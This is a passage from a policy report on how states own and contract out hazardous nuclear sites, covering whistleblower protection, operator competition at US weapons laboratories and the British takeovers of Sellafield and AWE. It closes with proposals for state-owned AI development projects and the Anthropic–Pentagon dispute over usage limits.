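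The lawsuits took much longer. Tamosaitis complained to the Department of Labor in 2010 and sued in federal court the following year after it failed to reach a decision. A judge ruled against him in 2012. URS laid him off in October 2013. In 2014 a federal appeals court revived his claim against the URS subsidiary that had employed him and held that he could have a jury trial. It upheld the dismissal of his claims against the Department of Energy and the parent company. His separate state lawsuit against Bechtel failed.

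AECOM, which had bought URS, settled the case in August 2015, shortly before the jury trial. It agreed to pay him $4.1 million without admitting wrongdoing, so no court decided why URS had removed him.

His technical concerns had more effect. In 2012 the department halted construction on parts of the plant because of unresolved questions, including some about mixing. In 2016 Bechtel and URS agreed to pay $125 million to settle government claims that they had charged for substandard work and used federal money for lobbying, again without admitting liability. Tamosaitis was one of three whistleblowers behind that case.

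### What protects an employee who speaks up

Operators' employees can use several laws, with very different deadlines.

| Protection | Where the employee complains | Deadline | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal contractor law | The agency's inspector general, then federal court | Three years | Reinstatement, back pay, legal fees |
| Energy Reorganization Act, for nuclear safety | The Department of Labor, then federal court if it has not decided within a year | 180 days | Reinstatement, back pay, damages |
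| The Energy Department's own rules | The department | 90 days | Reinstatement, back pay, legal costs |

The contractor law protects reports of lawbreaking related to the contract, gross mismanagement or waste, and a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", according to the National Law Review's *EO 14438 Raises Whistleblower Retaliation Risks for Federal Contractors* (2026). Employees can make these reports to a member of Congress, and no employment agreement can remove that right. But an engineer with an early doubt about a design may not yet be able to identify a specific danger. The law also excludes the intelligence agencies, which could affect laboratory staff who do intelligence work, though other rules protect some of them.

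None of these laws allows an employee to give classified information to someone who isn't authorised to receive it. Cleared staff can take a classified concern to the department's inspector general or to congressional committee staff who have the right clearance and a need to know. They should first ask for a secure meeting and leave the classified details out of the request. This gives an engineer at a weapons site a lawful way to report a danger without going to a newspaper.

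An employee with a security clearance has an extra reason to stay silent about hazards, because losing the clearance can mean losing the job. Since a Supreme Court decision in 1988, courts have been very reluctant to question the government's reasons for revoking a clearance. Federal law forbids revoking one in retaliation for a lawful report, but employees mostly have to rely on reviews within the government to challenge a revocation.

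Confidentiality agreements can also discourage people from speaking. Congress attaches conditions to agencies' annual funding that restrict such agreements, and the Department of Energy (2026) listed those conditions in a March letter on contracting. These conditions do not always work as intended. Holland & Knight's *Between A Rock And A Hard Place* (2026) reports that when two senators made inquiries in 2020, contractors replied that existing agreements limited their cooperation with Congress.

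### Who pays for retaliation

As owner, the Energy Department has rarely punished operators for retaliating against whistleblowers. GAO found in 2016 that the department had issued only two violation notices for retaliation in 20 years. In 2013 the department decided that it lacked the authority to enforce part of its ban on retaliation over nuclear safety issues. After the audit, it changed its rules to say that it could impose fines.

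GAO also criticised the department for letting contractors assess for themselves whether employees felt free to speak up. The contractors often used unreliable methods that could make a workplace look more open than it was. Employees who are afraid to speak up are unlikely to say so in a survey run by their employer.

Taxpayers often pay for the operator's lawyers. In 2003 GAO reported that the department had reimbursed its contractors more than $300 million for lawsuits of all kinds over about five years. If the final ruling in a retaliation case goes against the operator, it cannot keep reimbursement for its defence. If it wins, it can usually recover its costs, and if the parties settle, the contracting officer decides which costs are reasonable. The employee has to find the money for a lawyer or persuade one to wait for payment.

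This gives the operator a reason to fight an employee's claim for years and then settle before a verdict. The owner could weaken that incentive by refusing to pay defence costs until the case ends, and by reimbursing a settlement only after an independent official has judged the claim. Refusing all reimbursement would go too far, since some complaints are unfounded and an operator has to be able to dismiss an incompetent engineer.

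Contractors can also keep evidence from the owner by claiming legal privilege. When the inspector general examined the dismissal of Donna Busche, a safety manager on the same Hanford project, Bechtel and URS withheld several thousand documents on that ground. The inspector general said that it could not reach a conclusion without them. An owner that wants to investigate retaliation needs a contract that settles access to such records before a dispute begins.

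### Congress and the White House

Employees can go to Congress if the owner doesn't address their concerns, and congressional committees can demand documents and testimony from the operator. This became more complicated on 20 November 2026, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14438, *Protecting the Executive's Privileges and Enhancing Efficiencies in Federal Contracting* (White House, 2026). Democrats had won control of both houses less than three weeks earlier.

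Under the order described in Mayer Brown's *President Trump Orders Federal Contractors To Route Congressional Requests* (2026), contractors must now immediately tell the White House and their agency about any congressional request concerning their "communications or work with the executive branch". They must also follow instructions to withhold communications that the White House or the agency considers covered by executive privilege, the president's power to keep certain internal discussions confidential. If they disobey, agencies must consider cancelling their contracts or barring them from federal work. The duties also apply to subcontractors and to requests Congress made before the order.

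According to Taft's *Executive Order 14438 Creates New Notice And Coordination Requirements For Congressional Requests* (2026), the order applies to procurement contracts. Those would include the management and operating contracts at the weapons sites.

There is a serious argument for some coordination. Officials may share less information with contractors if they expect Congress to see it, as the order states in a passage quoted in FedScoop's *Government contractors must alert White House of congressional requests, order says*. A weapons laboratory cannot advise the government well without knowing its plans. Contractors also consulted agencies and the White House under earlier presidents, but Holland & Knight point out that threatening punishment in an executive order is new.

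Contractors do not need White House permission to appear before Congress, as Moore & Van Allen's *New Executive Order Requires Federal Contractors to Notify the White House* (2026) explains. The order also does not protect them from prosecution for contempt if they defy a valid subpoena. Only the president can claim executive privilege, so an operator that relies on its agency's opinion may still be breaking the law. The Justice Department has long held that officials who withhold information on the president's instructions cannot be prosecuted, but Holland & Knight note that the department's opinions do not address contractors. The director of Los Alamos, who works for Triad, could therefore face a legal risk that an NNSA official would not.

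Even so, most operators would probably follow the White House's instructions. Triad, for example, would have no work if it lost its only contract. The Justice Department, which answers to the president, decides whether to prosecute contempt, and it is unlikely to charge a company for obeying him. A later administration might, because prosecutors have five years to bring a case.

The effect on safety oversight depends partly on what counts as a "congressional request", which the order does not define. If the term includes questions from GAO, which works for Congress, the White House could learn about a site audit as soon as the auditors contacted the operator. The order also sets no time limit for deciding whether information is privileged. A long review could make a hazard report useless even if Congress eventually received all of it.

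The owner's officials face a similar restriction. CBS News' *Trump's new executive order tells federal contractors to check with White House* reports that, four days before the order, the White House told agencies to get its approval before agreeing to testify. Congress can often check an agency's account against the contractor's, but this is less useful if the same office coordinates both.

Employees keep their right to report misconduct or danger to Congress, and an employer generally cannot make them ask permission first. But Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar, notes that whistleblower law does not protect a company from losing its contract for answering Congress. She also called the order "clearly unconstitutional". If the order survives, a committee may still hear from a worried engineer but struggle to get the company records needed to check the engineer's claims.

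## Replacing the operator or taking the work back

When fines, fee cuts and outside criticism fail, the owner can replace the operator or run the site itself. Gregory Friedman, the Energy Department's inspector general for 17 years, told the Center for Public Integrity that putting a contract out to bid again was "the ultimate carrot and the ultimate stick".

Losing the contract costs an operator far more than a fee cut. A contract change by the Department of Energy (2022) set the Sandia operator's fees at $37.4 million for fiscal 2025 and $63.8 million for the following 19 months, or about $40 million a year. Missing out on another ten years would therefore mean losing around $400 million in fees, whereas the fee cuts after the accidents at Livermore and Sandia were each below $1 million. A new operator also brings its own senior managers, so the people who set the schedule may lose their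 jobs.

The threat of replacement can work even if the operator stays. When the department opened the Brookhaven National Laboratory contract to competition, the incumbent was the only bidder. It still changed its leadership, reduced its annual fee and markedly improved its safety performance, according to officials quoted in GAO's *Additional Actions Could Further Strengthen Competition* (2023). Those officials had run the competition and had reason to call it a success, but the incumbent is unlikely to have cut its fee unless it thought it might lose.

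### When the threat stops working

The effect on safety depends on how likely the owner is to act. In the invented contract from earlier, a shortcut earned the operator an extra $7.5 million. Suppose a ten-year extension would bring the operator $40 million a year, worth about $281 million when it starts (at a 7 per cent discount rate). The owner has a one-in-three chance of discovering the shortcut, and an incumbent that has to compete has an even chance of losing. The table gives the operator's expected loss from taking the shortcut.

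| Chance that the owner holds a competition after discovering the shortcut | Extension due now | Extension due in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| One in two | $23.4 million | $11.9 million |
| One in ten | $4.7 million | $2.4 million |

If the owner usually extends the contract anyway, the bottom row applies, and the operator benefits from taking the shortcut. The threat of losing the contract is also weakest just after an extension, and a manager who plans to retire in five years may ignore it altogether.

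Owners end up in the bottom row partly because few organisations can run such a site. GAO counted only 19 companies, universities and other bodies in the bidding for the six management and operating contracts that the department opened to competition between fiscal 2015 and 2020. Nine large contracts of other kinds attracted 61 participants. Some bidders call each other "competimates" because they are partners in one bid and rivals in the next. GAO's *Actions Needed to Strengthen Acquisition Planning for Management and Operating Contracts* (2016) puts the cost of preparing a bid at $3 million to $5 million, and a good incumbent can look unbeatable. Two laboratories even stand on land owned by the universities that run them.

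Another reason is that most employees at a laboratory keep their jobs whoever wins the contract, because no new operator could recruit thousands of cleared specialists in a few months. Keeping them makes a change of operator possible but limits what it can achieve, because the technicians who took shortcuts under the old company, and the people who taught them to, will be working in the same building for the new one.

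The owner may also depend on the operator for the knowledge it needs to judge a replacement. Operators often write the long-term strategy for their sites, and GAO found in 2012 that NNSA relied heavily on their budget estimates without thoroughly checking them. In fiscal 2014 the department had about 13,000 employees and 94,000 contractor workers. If the incumbent warns that a handover would delay a warhead by two years, few officials will be able to tell whether that is true.

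### The owner's choices

| Choice | Main attraction | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the contract | Keeps experienced managers and avoids disruption | Rewards the incumbent without testing the alternatives |
| Compete it | Brings new managers, terms and ideas | Takes years and may attract only one bid |
| Split it | Attracts specialists and more bidders | Creates gaps between contractors' responsibilities |
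| Terminate it early | Removes a bad operator quickly | Leaves little time to find a successor |
| Take the work in-house | Removes the fee and a layer of management | Needs managers whom the state may not have |

Splitting a contract can attract more bidders. The department received one offer when it put the whole Savannah River site out to bid in 1989. After it separated the liquid waste work from the rest, it received two offers for each contract. At Hanford, three groups bid for the main contract in 1996, and five bid for the later contract to provide roads, power and other services. But when intruders broke into the Y-12 plant, one company maintained the cameras and another employed the guards, so an owner who splits the work has to keep each safety system within one contract.

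The department rarely terminates a contract for poor performance. It prefers to let the contract run out, which gives it time to choose a successor but leaves a failing operator in charge of a hazardous site for years.

Officials have also quickly ruled out running sites themselves. In one plan, the department rejected the idea because its existing federal workforce could not run the laboratory. GAO pointed out that the department would not have to rely only on that workforce. A state could take over the operator's employees along with the site, as Britain did.

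### How often American operators face a competition

At the end of 2015, the department's 22 management and operating contracts averaged almost 13 years in length, or 17 if the department used every remaining extension. Other federal contracts normally last no more than five years. The longest of the 22, for a physics laboratory at Stanford University, had run for almost 55 years, and the department had never opened it to competition. About half of the spending under the 22 contracts went to operators that had won without competition or as the only bidder.

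Officials told GAO that long contracts are useful because an operator with only a few years left has little reason to train staff or look after the site. Under federal rules, an agency should replace an incumbent only if it can reasonably expect a meaningful improvement in performance or cost. According to GAO's *Contract Reform*, the department had opened its laboratory contracts to competition mainly when the operator was a for-profit company, when the laboratory's mission changed or when performance was unsatisfactory.

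But for 16 of the 22 contracts, the department's planning documents considered only extending the contract or inviting bids for a similar one. An operator that knows this can predict most of what the department will decide years in advance.

### Los Alamos changes hands twice

| Period | Operator | Type | Yearly fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1943 to 2006 | University of California | State university | Below $10 million |
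| 2006 to 2018 | Los Alamos National Security: University of California, Bechtel, BWX Technologies, URS | For-profit consortium | About $60 million available |
| Since 2018 | Triad: Battelle, Texas A&M, University of California | Non-profit consortium | Up to $30 million under the solicitation; up to $49.7 million by the sixth year |

After scandals over purchasing and missing property at the laboratory, the department decided in 2003 to compete the contract for the first time. It offered a much larger fee to attract industrial management. The winning consortium took over in June 2006 and could have earned extra years on the contract, up to 2026. According to GAO's *Review of the National Nuclear Security Administration Report on the Los Alamos* (2019), it lost that chance because it failed to meet safety performance requirements from fiscal 2012 to 2015. The burst waste drum was among the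 failures of that period.

The next competition, in 2017 and 2018, moved the laboratory back towards its earlier model. ExchangeMonitor's *Morning Briefing* (2018) reports that the solicitation allowed an annual fee of up to $30 million for the core weapons work. In ExchangeMonitor's *Returning Los Alamos to Non-Profit Mindset Key to Big Triad Win* (2018), a University of California executive said that dropping the profit-seeking mindset had been key to winning.

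Two members of the losing operator bid again, Bechtel with Purdue University and BWX Technologies with Jacobs, according to ExchangeMonitor. The University of California, also a member, won with new partners and so has been part of all three operators. A consortium can lose a contract for poor safety while its members stay in the same business, which makes the loss a weaker deterrent than it looks. The owner could hold members responsible by scoring each one on its own part in the old operator's record.

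NNSA estimated that the competition cost $14.8 million and would save $76.1 million over ten years. The savings were less than 0.4 per cent of the roughly $20 billion ten-year value of the contract, so the case for changing operators depended mostly on performance. NNSA's report to Congress did not explain the assumptions behind the savings. It also left out any expected improvement in safety culture, even though this was one of the main reasons for the competition, so Congress had no target for judging the new operator.

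Triad's contract includes a clause on safety culture, but the laboratory's safety record in fiscal 2025 was mixed. Triad has gone eight years without an accident as costly as the drum accident, but such accidents are too rare for that to prove much.

### Sandia changes hands once

Martin Marietta, later part of Lockheed Martin, won the Sandia contract in 1993, and the government then extended it several times without competition. When NNSA extended it again in 2014, it wrote that it still planned to open the contract to competition eventually and wanted time to consider several studies of how it governed its laboratories, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Vol 18 No 20*.

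This time the competition went ahead. Four groups bid, including the incumbent, and a Honeywell subsidiary, National Technology and Engineering Solutions of Sandia, took over in May 2017. GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration Contracting* (2018) reports that the subsidiary offered the lowest cost and a lower fee than the incumbent's. The competition and handover cost about $11.4 million, and NNSA expected to save $16 million. The savings came from smaller staff bonuses rather than better management of the laboratory. GAO thought the savings could be considerably larger, but officials told the auditors that they did not want to draw attention to their source.

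All of Sandia's top managers and many of its middle managers left when the operator changed, according to a National Academies panel. The panel worried that the departures would break up long relationships and lose knowledge of what the government needed. It also thought contracts of five to ten years were a poor fit for laboratories that have to plan decades ahead.

NNSA found no immediate harm. Safety and security incidents did not increase during the competition, and deliveries stayed on schedule. These measures are easy to count over a short period, but they cannot show longer-term effects, such as whether an experienced manager who left in 2017 would have spotted a design problem in 2022.

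The new contract had a base period of five years and five one-year options, which should have let NNSA decide each year whether to extend it. Instead, NNSA exercised all five at once, which gave the operator more secure tenure but gave up four later chances to decline an extension. A spokesperson cited the operator's past performance and heavy workload, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 26 No. 17*. NNSA did the same for Triad, which became the third weapons contractor that year to have all its options exercised, according to Defense Daily's *LANL Prime Is Latest To Have Entire Option Package Picked Up*.

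### Ten more years without a competition

NNSA has since extended the Sandia contract by up to ten years, to April 2037, and posted a justification for not seeking other offers. The extension could be worth about $63.55 billion, according to Defense Daily. That would average about $6.4 billion a year, compared with about $2.5 billion a year in the original five-year base period.

In *National Nuclear Security Administration System of Management and Operating Contracts*, NNSA had already argued generally for fewer competitions. Six of its eight contracts were due to expire in 2026 and 2027. Holding several competitions at once would have made it harder for bidders to find good senior managers, and would have taken up much of NNSA leaders' time while they were running seven weapons programmes. The agency therefore planned to put one contract out to competition every other year, and to judge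 beforehand whether a competition at Sandia, Los Alamos or Nevada would meaningfully improve cost or performance. Its provisional timetable put the next Sandia competition in 2036 and the next at Los Alamos in 2038.

This is a reasonable argument for spacing out the competitions, but a weaker one for ten years at Sandia, since NNSA could have extended the contract by three or four and still avoided the rush. Sandia's operator earned an "excellent" rating in fiscal 2025, so NNSA may well be right that a rival would not do better, but it will not find out because it did not ask for offers.

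The threat is more immediate at some production plants. NNSA asked for bids to run Savannah River in February 2026 and received them in May. It then extended the contract of the incumbent, led by Fluor, to September 2027 while it reviewed the bids (Bennet, 2026, *NNSA Extends Savannah River Site Contract with SRNS Through 2027*). At Pantex, the operator that won in 2024 has a five-year base period and three five-year options, so it could stay for 20 years but must pass a review at each step.

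### Sellafield

Sellafield, on the coast of north-west England, stores most of Britain's nuclear waste, some of it in decaying ponds and silos from the 1940s and 1950s. The Nuclear Decommissioning Authority, a public body, has owned the site since 2005. Sellafield Ltd employs the staff and holds the safety licence. In November 2008 the authority transferred the company's shares to Nuclear Management Partners, a consortium of URS, AMEC and Areva, under a contract that could last 17 years.

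The authority reimbursed the site's costs and paid a performance fee, which passed to the consortium as dividends. In 2011–12 the fee was £54 million. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee complained in 2013 that only two of 14 major projects were on track that year. The estimated cost of cleaning up the site had reached £67.5 billion and was still rising. The authority nevertheless renewed the contract for another five years in 2013, and the committee urged it to end the deal if performance didn't improve.

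In January 2015 the government announced that it would take back ownership of Sellafield Ltd. It said a private parent company suited sites where the work was well defined, but Sellafield was too complex and uncertain for the state to pass on much of the risk. Ending the contract cost only about £430,000 in termination fees, because the authority had kept the right to leave early. The authority took back the shares on 1 April 2016. The workforce and the licence stayed with Sellafield Ltd throughout.

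Some things then improved. The National Audit Office, which audits British government spending, reported in 2018 that the expected overspend on major projects had fallen from 60 per cent in 2015 to 29 per cent in 2017. Sellafield has since begun removing waste from all four of its most hazardous ponds and silos. But the authority had cancelled three projects after spending £586 million on them. By 2024 the auditors put the lifetime cost at £136 billion, almost 19 per cent more than in 2019 after inflation, and work on the oldest buildings was running years late.

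The safety record is equally hard to interpret. Under the consortium, a court fined Sellafield Ltd £700,000 in 2013 for sending radioactive waste to an ordinary landfill site. Under state ownership, courts fined it £380,000 after a worker was contaminated with plutonium in 2017, and £332,500 in 2024 for weak cyber security. One silo has also been leaking radioactive water into the ground.

A competition to choose an operator can go wrong. In 2014 the authority chose a consortium of Cavendish and Fluor to clean up a dozen other old nuclear sites, most of them Magnox power stations. A losing bidder sued, and the High Court ruled in 2016 that the authority had scored the bids wrongly. The authority paid nearly £100 million to settle with the losing bidders and ended the contract nine years early, partly because there was much more work than the bidders had been told. It took the sites back in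 2019.

### The Atomic Weapons Establishment

Britain's warhead factories had private managers for longer. The Ministry of Defence kept the land and buildings at Aldermaston and Burghfield but brought in a contractor in 1993, and replaced it in 2000 with a second consortium, whose contract was to last until 2025. By the end, Lockheed Martin owned 51 per cent of the consortium, and Jacobs and Serco owned 24.5 per cent each. As at Sellafield, the consortium held the shares in the company that employed the staff, in this case AWE plc.

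The companies took their profit as dividends. Serco valued its share at about £17 million for 2020, which implies nearly £70 million a year for all three.

In 2020 the National Audit Office reported that the largest project, a new warhead assembly plant at Burghfield, was more than six years late and that its cost had risen from £734 million to £1.8 billion. It put only part of the blame on the contractor. Construction had begun before the design was ready, and the contract made the ministry pay most of the extra cost.

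In November 2020 the government announced that it would end the contract early, and AWE plc became a state-owned company on 1 July 2021. The government praised the contractors' work and did not accuse them of running the factories unsafely, but said that removing the commercial arrangement would make the ministry more agile and give taxpayers better value.

Secrecy makes the results difficult to judge. The ministry's ten-year cost forecast for nuclear weapons and submarines was £38 billion, or 62 per cent, higher in 2023 than a year earlier. But much of the increase was for submarines, which AWE doesn't build, and some reflected decisions to speed up the programme. The ministry has published too little about accidents and output at AWE for an outsider to compare the years before and after the change.

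### Whether ownership made the difference

None of these cases supports a confident conclusion. At Sellafield, the better project forecasts may be partly due to simpler management, but the comparison begins in 2015, when the consortium was still in charge, and some of the worst projects had been dropped. The later cost increases don't prove that state ownership failed either, because opening an old silo reveals problems whose cost no manager could have estimated in advance.

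A fair test would need a similar site that kept the same operator over the same period. When the Energy Department credited its new contracts at Hanford with saving $615 million, or 15 per cent, GAO objected that the department had not checked whether sites with unchanged contracts had made similar savings.

Taking the work back did at least end the dividends and remove a company that stood between the owner and the managers. At Sellafield the fee had been roughly 3 or 4 per cent of yearly spending, so stopping it could not pay for a large project overrun. A state-owned company can just as easily make the mistakes that auditors described most often, such as starting to build before finishing the design. This fits the earlier argument that public employment helps little if the owner is in a hurry.

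The British cases show that a state can take back a hazardous nuclear site without closing it. This was possible because one company employed the staff, held the licence and owned the site's procedures, and that company could change owners overnight.

### Keeping replacement credible

Before it signs the contract, an owner has to prepare for replacing the operator. It should require the operator to put the workforce, pensions and licences in a separate company, which the next operator or the state can take over whole. The contract should also give the state ownership of every safety analysis, maintenance history and operating procedure, and a lasting licence to any commercial software the site needs.

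The contract also needs *step-in rights*, which let the owner temporarily take control of some or all of the work without ending the contract. It should specify which events allow the owner to step in, such as the operator refusing to stop dangerous work or losing several key managers, and who gives orders and who is liable while the owner is in control. Without these terms, the owner may have to either tolerate a danger or end the contract before it can replace the operator.

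The state can use step-in rights only if it has people who can take over the work. It should employ enough engineers and operations managers to run the essential functions for perhaps six months, and have them work regularly inside the site. Once a year they could try to do a routine job using only the written records. If they fail, the operator has time to fix the records. These staff would also help the state judge the operator's warnings about delay. They would cost money every year and might never be needed, and the recent loss of federal staff at NNSA shows how easily a government can let such a reserve disappear.

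The owner should stagger the end dates of its contracts, as NNSA plans to, but keep each extension short and decide on it separately. The Energy Department starts planning at least two years before a contract ends. By then it should publish what the incumbent must achieve, including on safety, to avoid a competition, and have someone outside the programme check the result. Paying part of losing bidders' costs could attract more bidders. Even if two losing groups each received the full $5 million, the total would be less than 0.5 per cent of one year's spending at Los Alamos.

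An operator that expects to lose its contract may put off repairs, as Hausman warned about reactors facing closure. The owner should therefore inspect the site with the incoming operator before the handover, record every defect, and hold back part of the old operator's final fee until that work is done. If only one bid arrives, or none is good enough, the state's own team can run the site while the owner seeks new bids.

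## Proposals for a state-owned AI project run by private developers

The American government paid for its plutonium plants and then hired companies to run them. Private companies already own the leading AI models, the methods for making more of them and many of the computers that train them. A state that wanted a similar arrangement for AI would first have to build, buy or seize such assets.

The most important asset is a model's *weights*, the billions of numbers set during training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model, and a skilled team can retrain it to behave differently. A state that owns a data centre but not the weights has less control over the technology than the owner of a weapons laboratory does.

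### Who would own what

*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, a 2025 report on a forecasting workshop, defines a government-led project as one in which the government decides when training starts and stops, and gets a copy of the finished model to use as it sees fit. The first four forms in the table meet both conditions. William MacAskill proposes the allied partnership in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do almost any work people can.

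| Form | Who does the work | Computers | Model weights | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-led consortium | Two or more laboratories, private or public | Left to the agreement | The state has a copy; members may keep theirs | Left to the agreement |
| Single contractor | One company, under a voluntary contract | Left to the contract | The state has a copy; the company may keep one | Left to the contract |
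| State laboratory | A laboratory the state owns, perhaps with a private operator | Mainly the state's | The state's | The state's, unless it licenses them |
| Nationalised company | A company starts and a state laboratory finishes | Mainly the state's by the end | The state's | The state's, perhaps after compensation |
| Allied partnership | Companies under contract to several governments | Spread across the founding countries, half in the United States | Encrypted and split among the founders | Shared among investors and co-operating countries |

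A contractor that keeps its own copy of the model can continue to sell it, so it has a reason to hurry even if the state pays it a fixed fee. Two projects that are both called state-owned could therefore give the developer very different incentives.

The workshop report classifies a laboratory as a state laboratory if an agency owns it, even if a private body runs it, and gives Livermore as an example. By this definition, a Los Alamos for AI would be a state laboratory. The report also considers another American arrangement, in which the government legally compels one company to build the system.

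### A forecast from 2025

The workshop asked participants to assume that someone in the United States would build an "AIR-10", a system that makes leading teams ten times faster at improving AI algorithms, by the end of 2035. It then asked how likely a government-led project was to build the first one. In principle, one could test whether a system qualifies by giving some teams ten weeks without modern AI and others one week with the system, then having judges compare the results blind.

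Six professional forecasters and five specialists in American AI policy took part in the three-hour online session. It followed the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"). Each participant first made a private estimate and gave reasons. The organisers then showed everyone the estimates under pseudonyms, presented data on 35 past American technologies and led a discussion. Participants could revise their estimates at each stage, and the organisers averaged the final ones without asking the group to agree.

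The average was 34 per cent, made up of 14 per cent for a consortium, 9 for a single contractor, 4 each for a state laboratory and a nationalised company, and 3 for legal compulsion. The policy specialists averaged 40 per cent and the forecasters 28.

The form closest to Los Alamos therefore got only about 4 per cent, although a consortium could include such a laboratory and a nationalised project would end up in one. Four participants pointed out that government laboratories were far behind the companies in computing power and especially in talent. Others expected the government to move too slowly, or to acquire a system only after a company had built it.

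The historical data gave a higher figure than participants' initial estimates. The government had led 78 per cent of the very expensive projects and 57 per cent of the technologies with both civilian and military uses, but only 23 per cent of past AI breakthroughs. Giving all five groups of technologies equal weight produced an estimate of 59 per cent. Most participants raised their estimates slightly after seeing these data.

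The 34 per cent figure is a forecast made in 2025 by eleven people, who were very unsure of it. On average, they thought a perfectly informed forecaster might give any figure from 11 to 61 per cent. Discussion barely changed their estimates, since their first estimates accounted for about 90 per cent of the variation in their last. The question also excluded cases where a government bought the finished system or took over the project that built its successor, so the figure does not measure the overall chance of heavy state involvement.

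### Should the state be in charge?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a state-led project in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected that AI far more capable than people would determine which countries had military superiority, and thought AI companies' security was too weak to stop Chinese intelligence. A spy who copied a model's weights would get the benefit of the whole investment. In his view, only a government could vet the staff, protect the sites and put such a powerful system under a proper chain of command. He predicted some form of government project by 2027 or 2028, probably one in which the companies worked with the state much as Boeing or Lockheed Martin do.

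The threat of theft is the strongest part of this argument, because a company bears only some of the harm if a rival state steals its model. But state ownership doesn't guarantee good security. Three activists broke into Y-12, a state-owned nuclear weapons plant.

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examined the case for merging the Western AGI projects. They accept that a single project would probably be harder to steal from, but expect it to attract more determined thieves. The government could instead provide strong security to several companies, or require it of them.

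They are equally doubtful that a merger would slow the race to build AGI. Pooling the companies' computers might give the United States a longer lead over China, and therefore more time to pause if the systems became dangerous. But China might respond by merging its own projects. A government that had justified the merger by the need to beat China would also find it politically hard to stop. It would then be an owner under pressure to move quickly, as NASA was before the loss of Columbia.

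Hadshar and Davidson worry most about the concentration of power. Rival companies have the expertise and the motive to expose each other's malpractice, such as secretly training a model to serve someone's own interests. A single project could have checks and balances, but its leaders might drop them once they were powerful enough. Their best guess is that merging projects into one would do more harm than good, though they say nobody should be confident either way. Their argument is mainly against having one project, and a state can own more than one, as the United States does with the Los Alamos and Livermore laboratories.

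MacAskill tries to keep the advantages of a single project without giving one country control of it. The founding members would be the United States and eight allies, including Britain, Japan and the Netherlands. They would ban large training runs outside the project and hire one or more companies to develop the AI. He thinks a monopoly would let the project slow down at the most dangerous stage, when even a pause of a few months could be very valuable.

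The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes and could take most decisions alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or what goals to train into it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The United States would therefore need almost 15 percentage points more. The other eight founders would together hold 15 per cent. They would also have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. The weights would stay encrypted unless two-thirds of the founders agreed to unlock them.

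These checks are stronger than a treaty promise, if the encryption can be made to work. But MacAskill's summary does not list the pace of training among the major decisions, so the largest partner might still set it. MacAskill calls the plan tentative and expects many of its details to be wrong.

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes leaving ownership with one or more companies. People and governments around the world could buy shares, perhaps up to a limit of 20 per cent for any one country, whereas an American state project would exclude 95.8 per cent of the world's population. The host government would set safety rules and could halt development until the company met them, but it would promise not to nationalise the company. Bostrom argues that property and company law are better tested than any new institution, and that rivals who own part of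 a project have less reason to sabotage it.

Bostrom concedes that ordinary regulation could not keep up with very fast progress, and suggests placing officials inside the company or creating a public-private partnership. That would bring his model closer to a government-owned site with a field office. His plan also has to protect the company from seizure while leaving the state strong enough to stop the company. A government that wanted the technology badly enough might break its promise not to seize it.

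A public equity stake is a more limited form of state ownership. In August 2025 the US government agreed to take about 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel, and Bostrom would allow governments to invest in AI companies too. Taxpayers would share the profits, but the state would not get the models' weights. The state might become less willing to delay a profitable model, because the delay would cost the treasury money.

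Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has long criticised government control over new technology. He defends "permissionless innovation", the principle that people should be free to develop a technology unless there is a convincing case that it will cause serious harm. On this view, a state AI project would give officials too much power over what anyone may build, and would lose the experiments that competing companies carry out. The argument is weaker for disasters whose damage no company could afford to pay for.

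None of these writers says much about how to pay the developer for being careful. MacAskill's project would still hire companies, and Aschenbrenner's would probably rely on them too, so the problems of fees, liability and inspection would remain.

### What the American state owns so far

The American government has taken smaller steps. In November 2025 President Trump launched the *Genesis Mission*, an Energy Department programme to speed up scientific research with AI. The department was to connect its laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data, and use them to train models for research. The next month it announced agreements with 24 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. The programme uses state-owned laboratories, but the state does not take over the companies' work on AGI.

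Even some computers at these laboratories depend on private money. In October 2025, the department announced a partnership with the chipmaker AMD for two machines at Oak Ridge. An official said the companies would provide the capital and the machines, the department would host them, and both sides would share the computing power. That month the department also announced a partnership with Nvidia and Oracle for a machine with 100,000 Nvidia chips at Argonne.

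The laboratories also use commercial models. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to install one on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for scientists from all three weapons laboratories. The state owns the site and a great deal of secret data, but not the model. The developer still decides how to train the next version and on what terms to offer it.

Those terms can disrupt the laboratories' work. In early March 2026, NNSA told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's AI and sent the company stop-work orders, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The agency was carrying out a presidential order that arose from a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

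### Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could choose and attack a target without a human decision. The Pentagon had cleared the company for Top Secret work with these limits in place.

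In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on a new Pentagon platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. The company also believed that AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing law had not been written to address. Amodei offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it could not accept Anthropic's limits. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, later swore that the company had also offered wording that disclaimed any right to veto lawful military decisions, as quoted in *Anthropic vs DoW 6 The Court Rules*.

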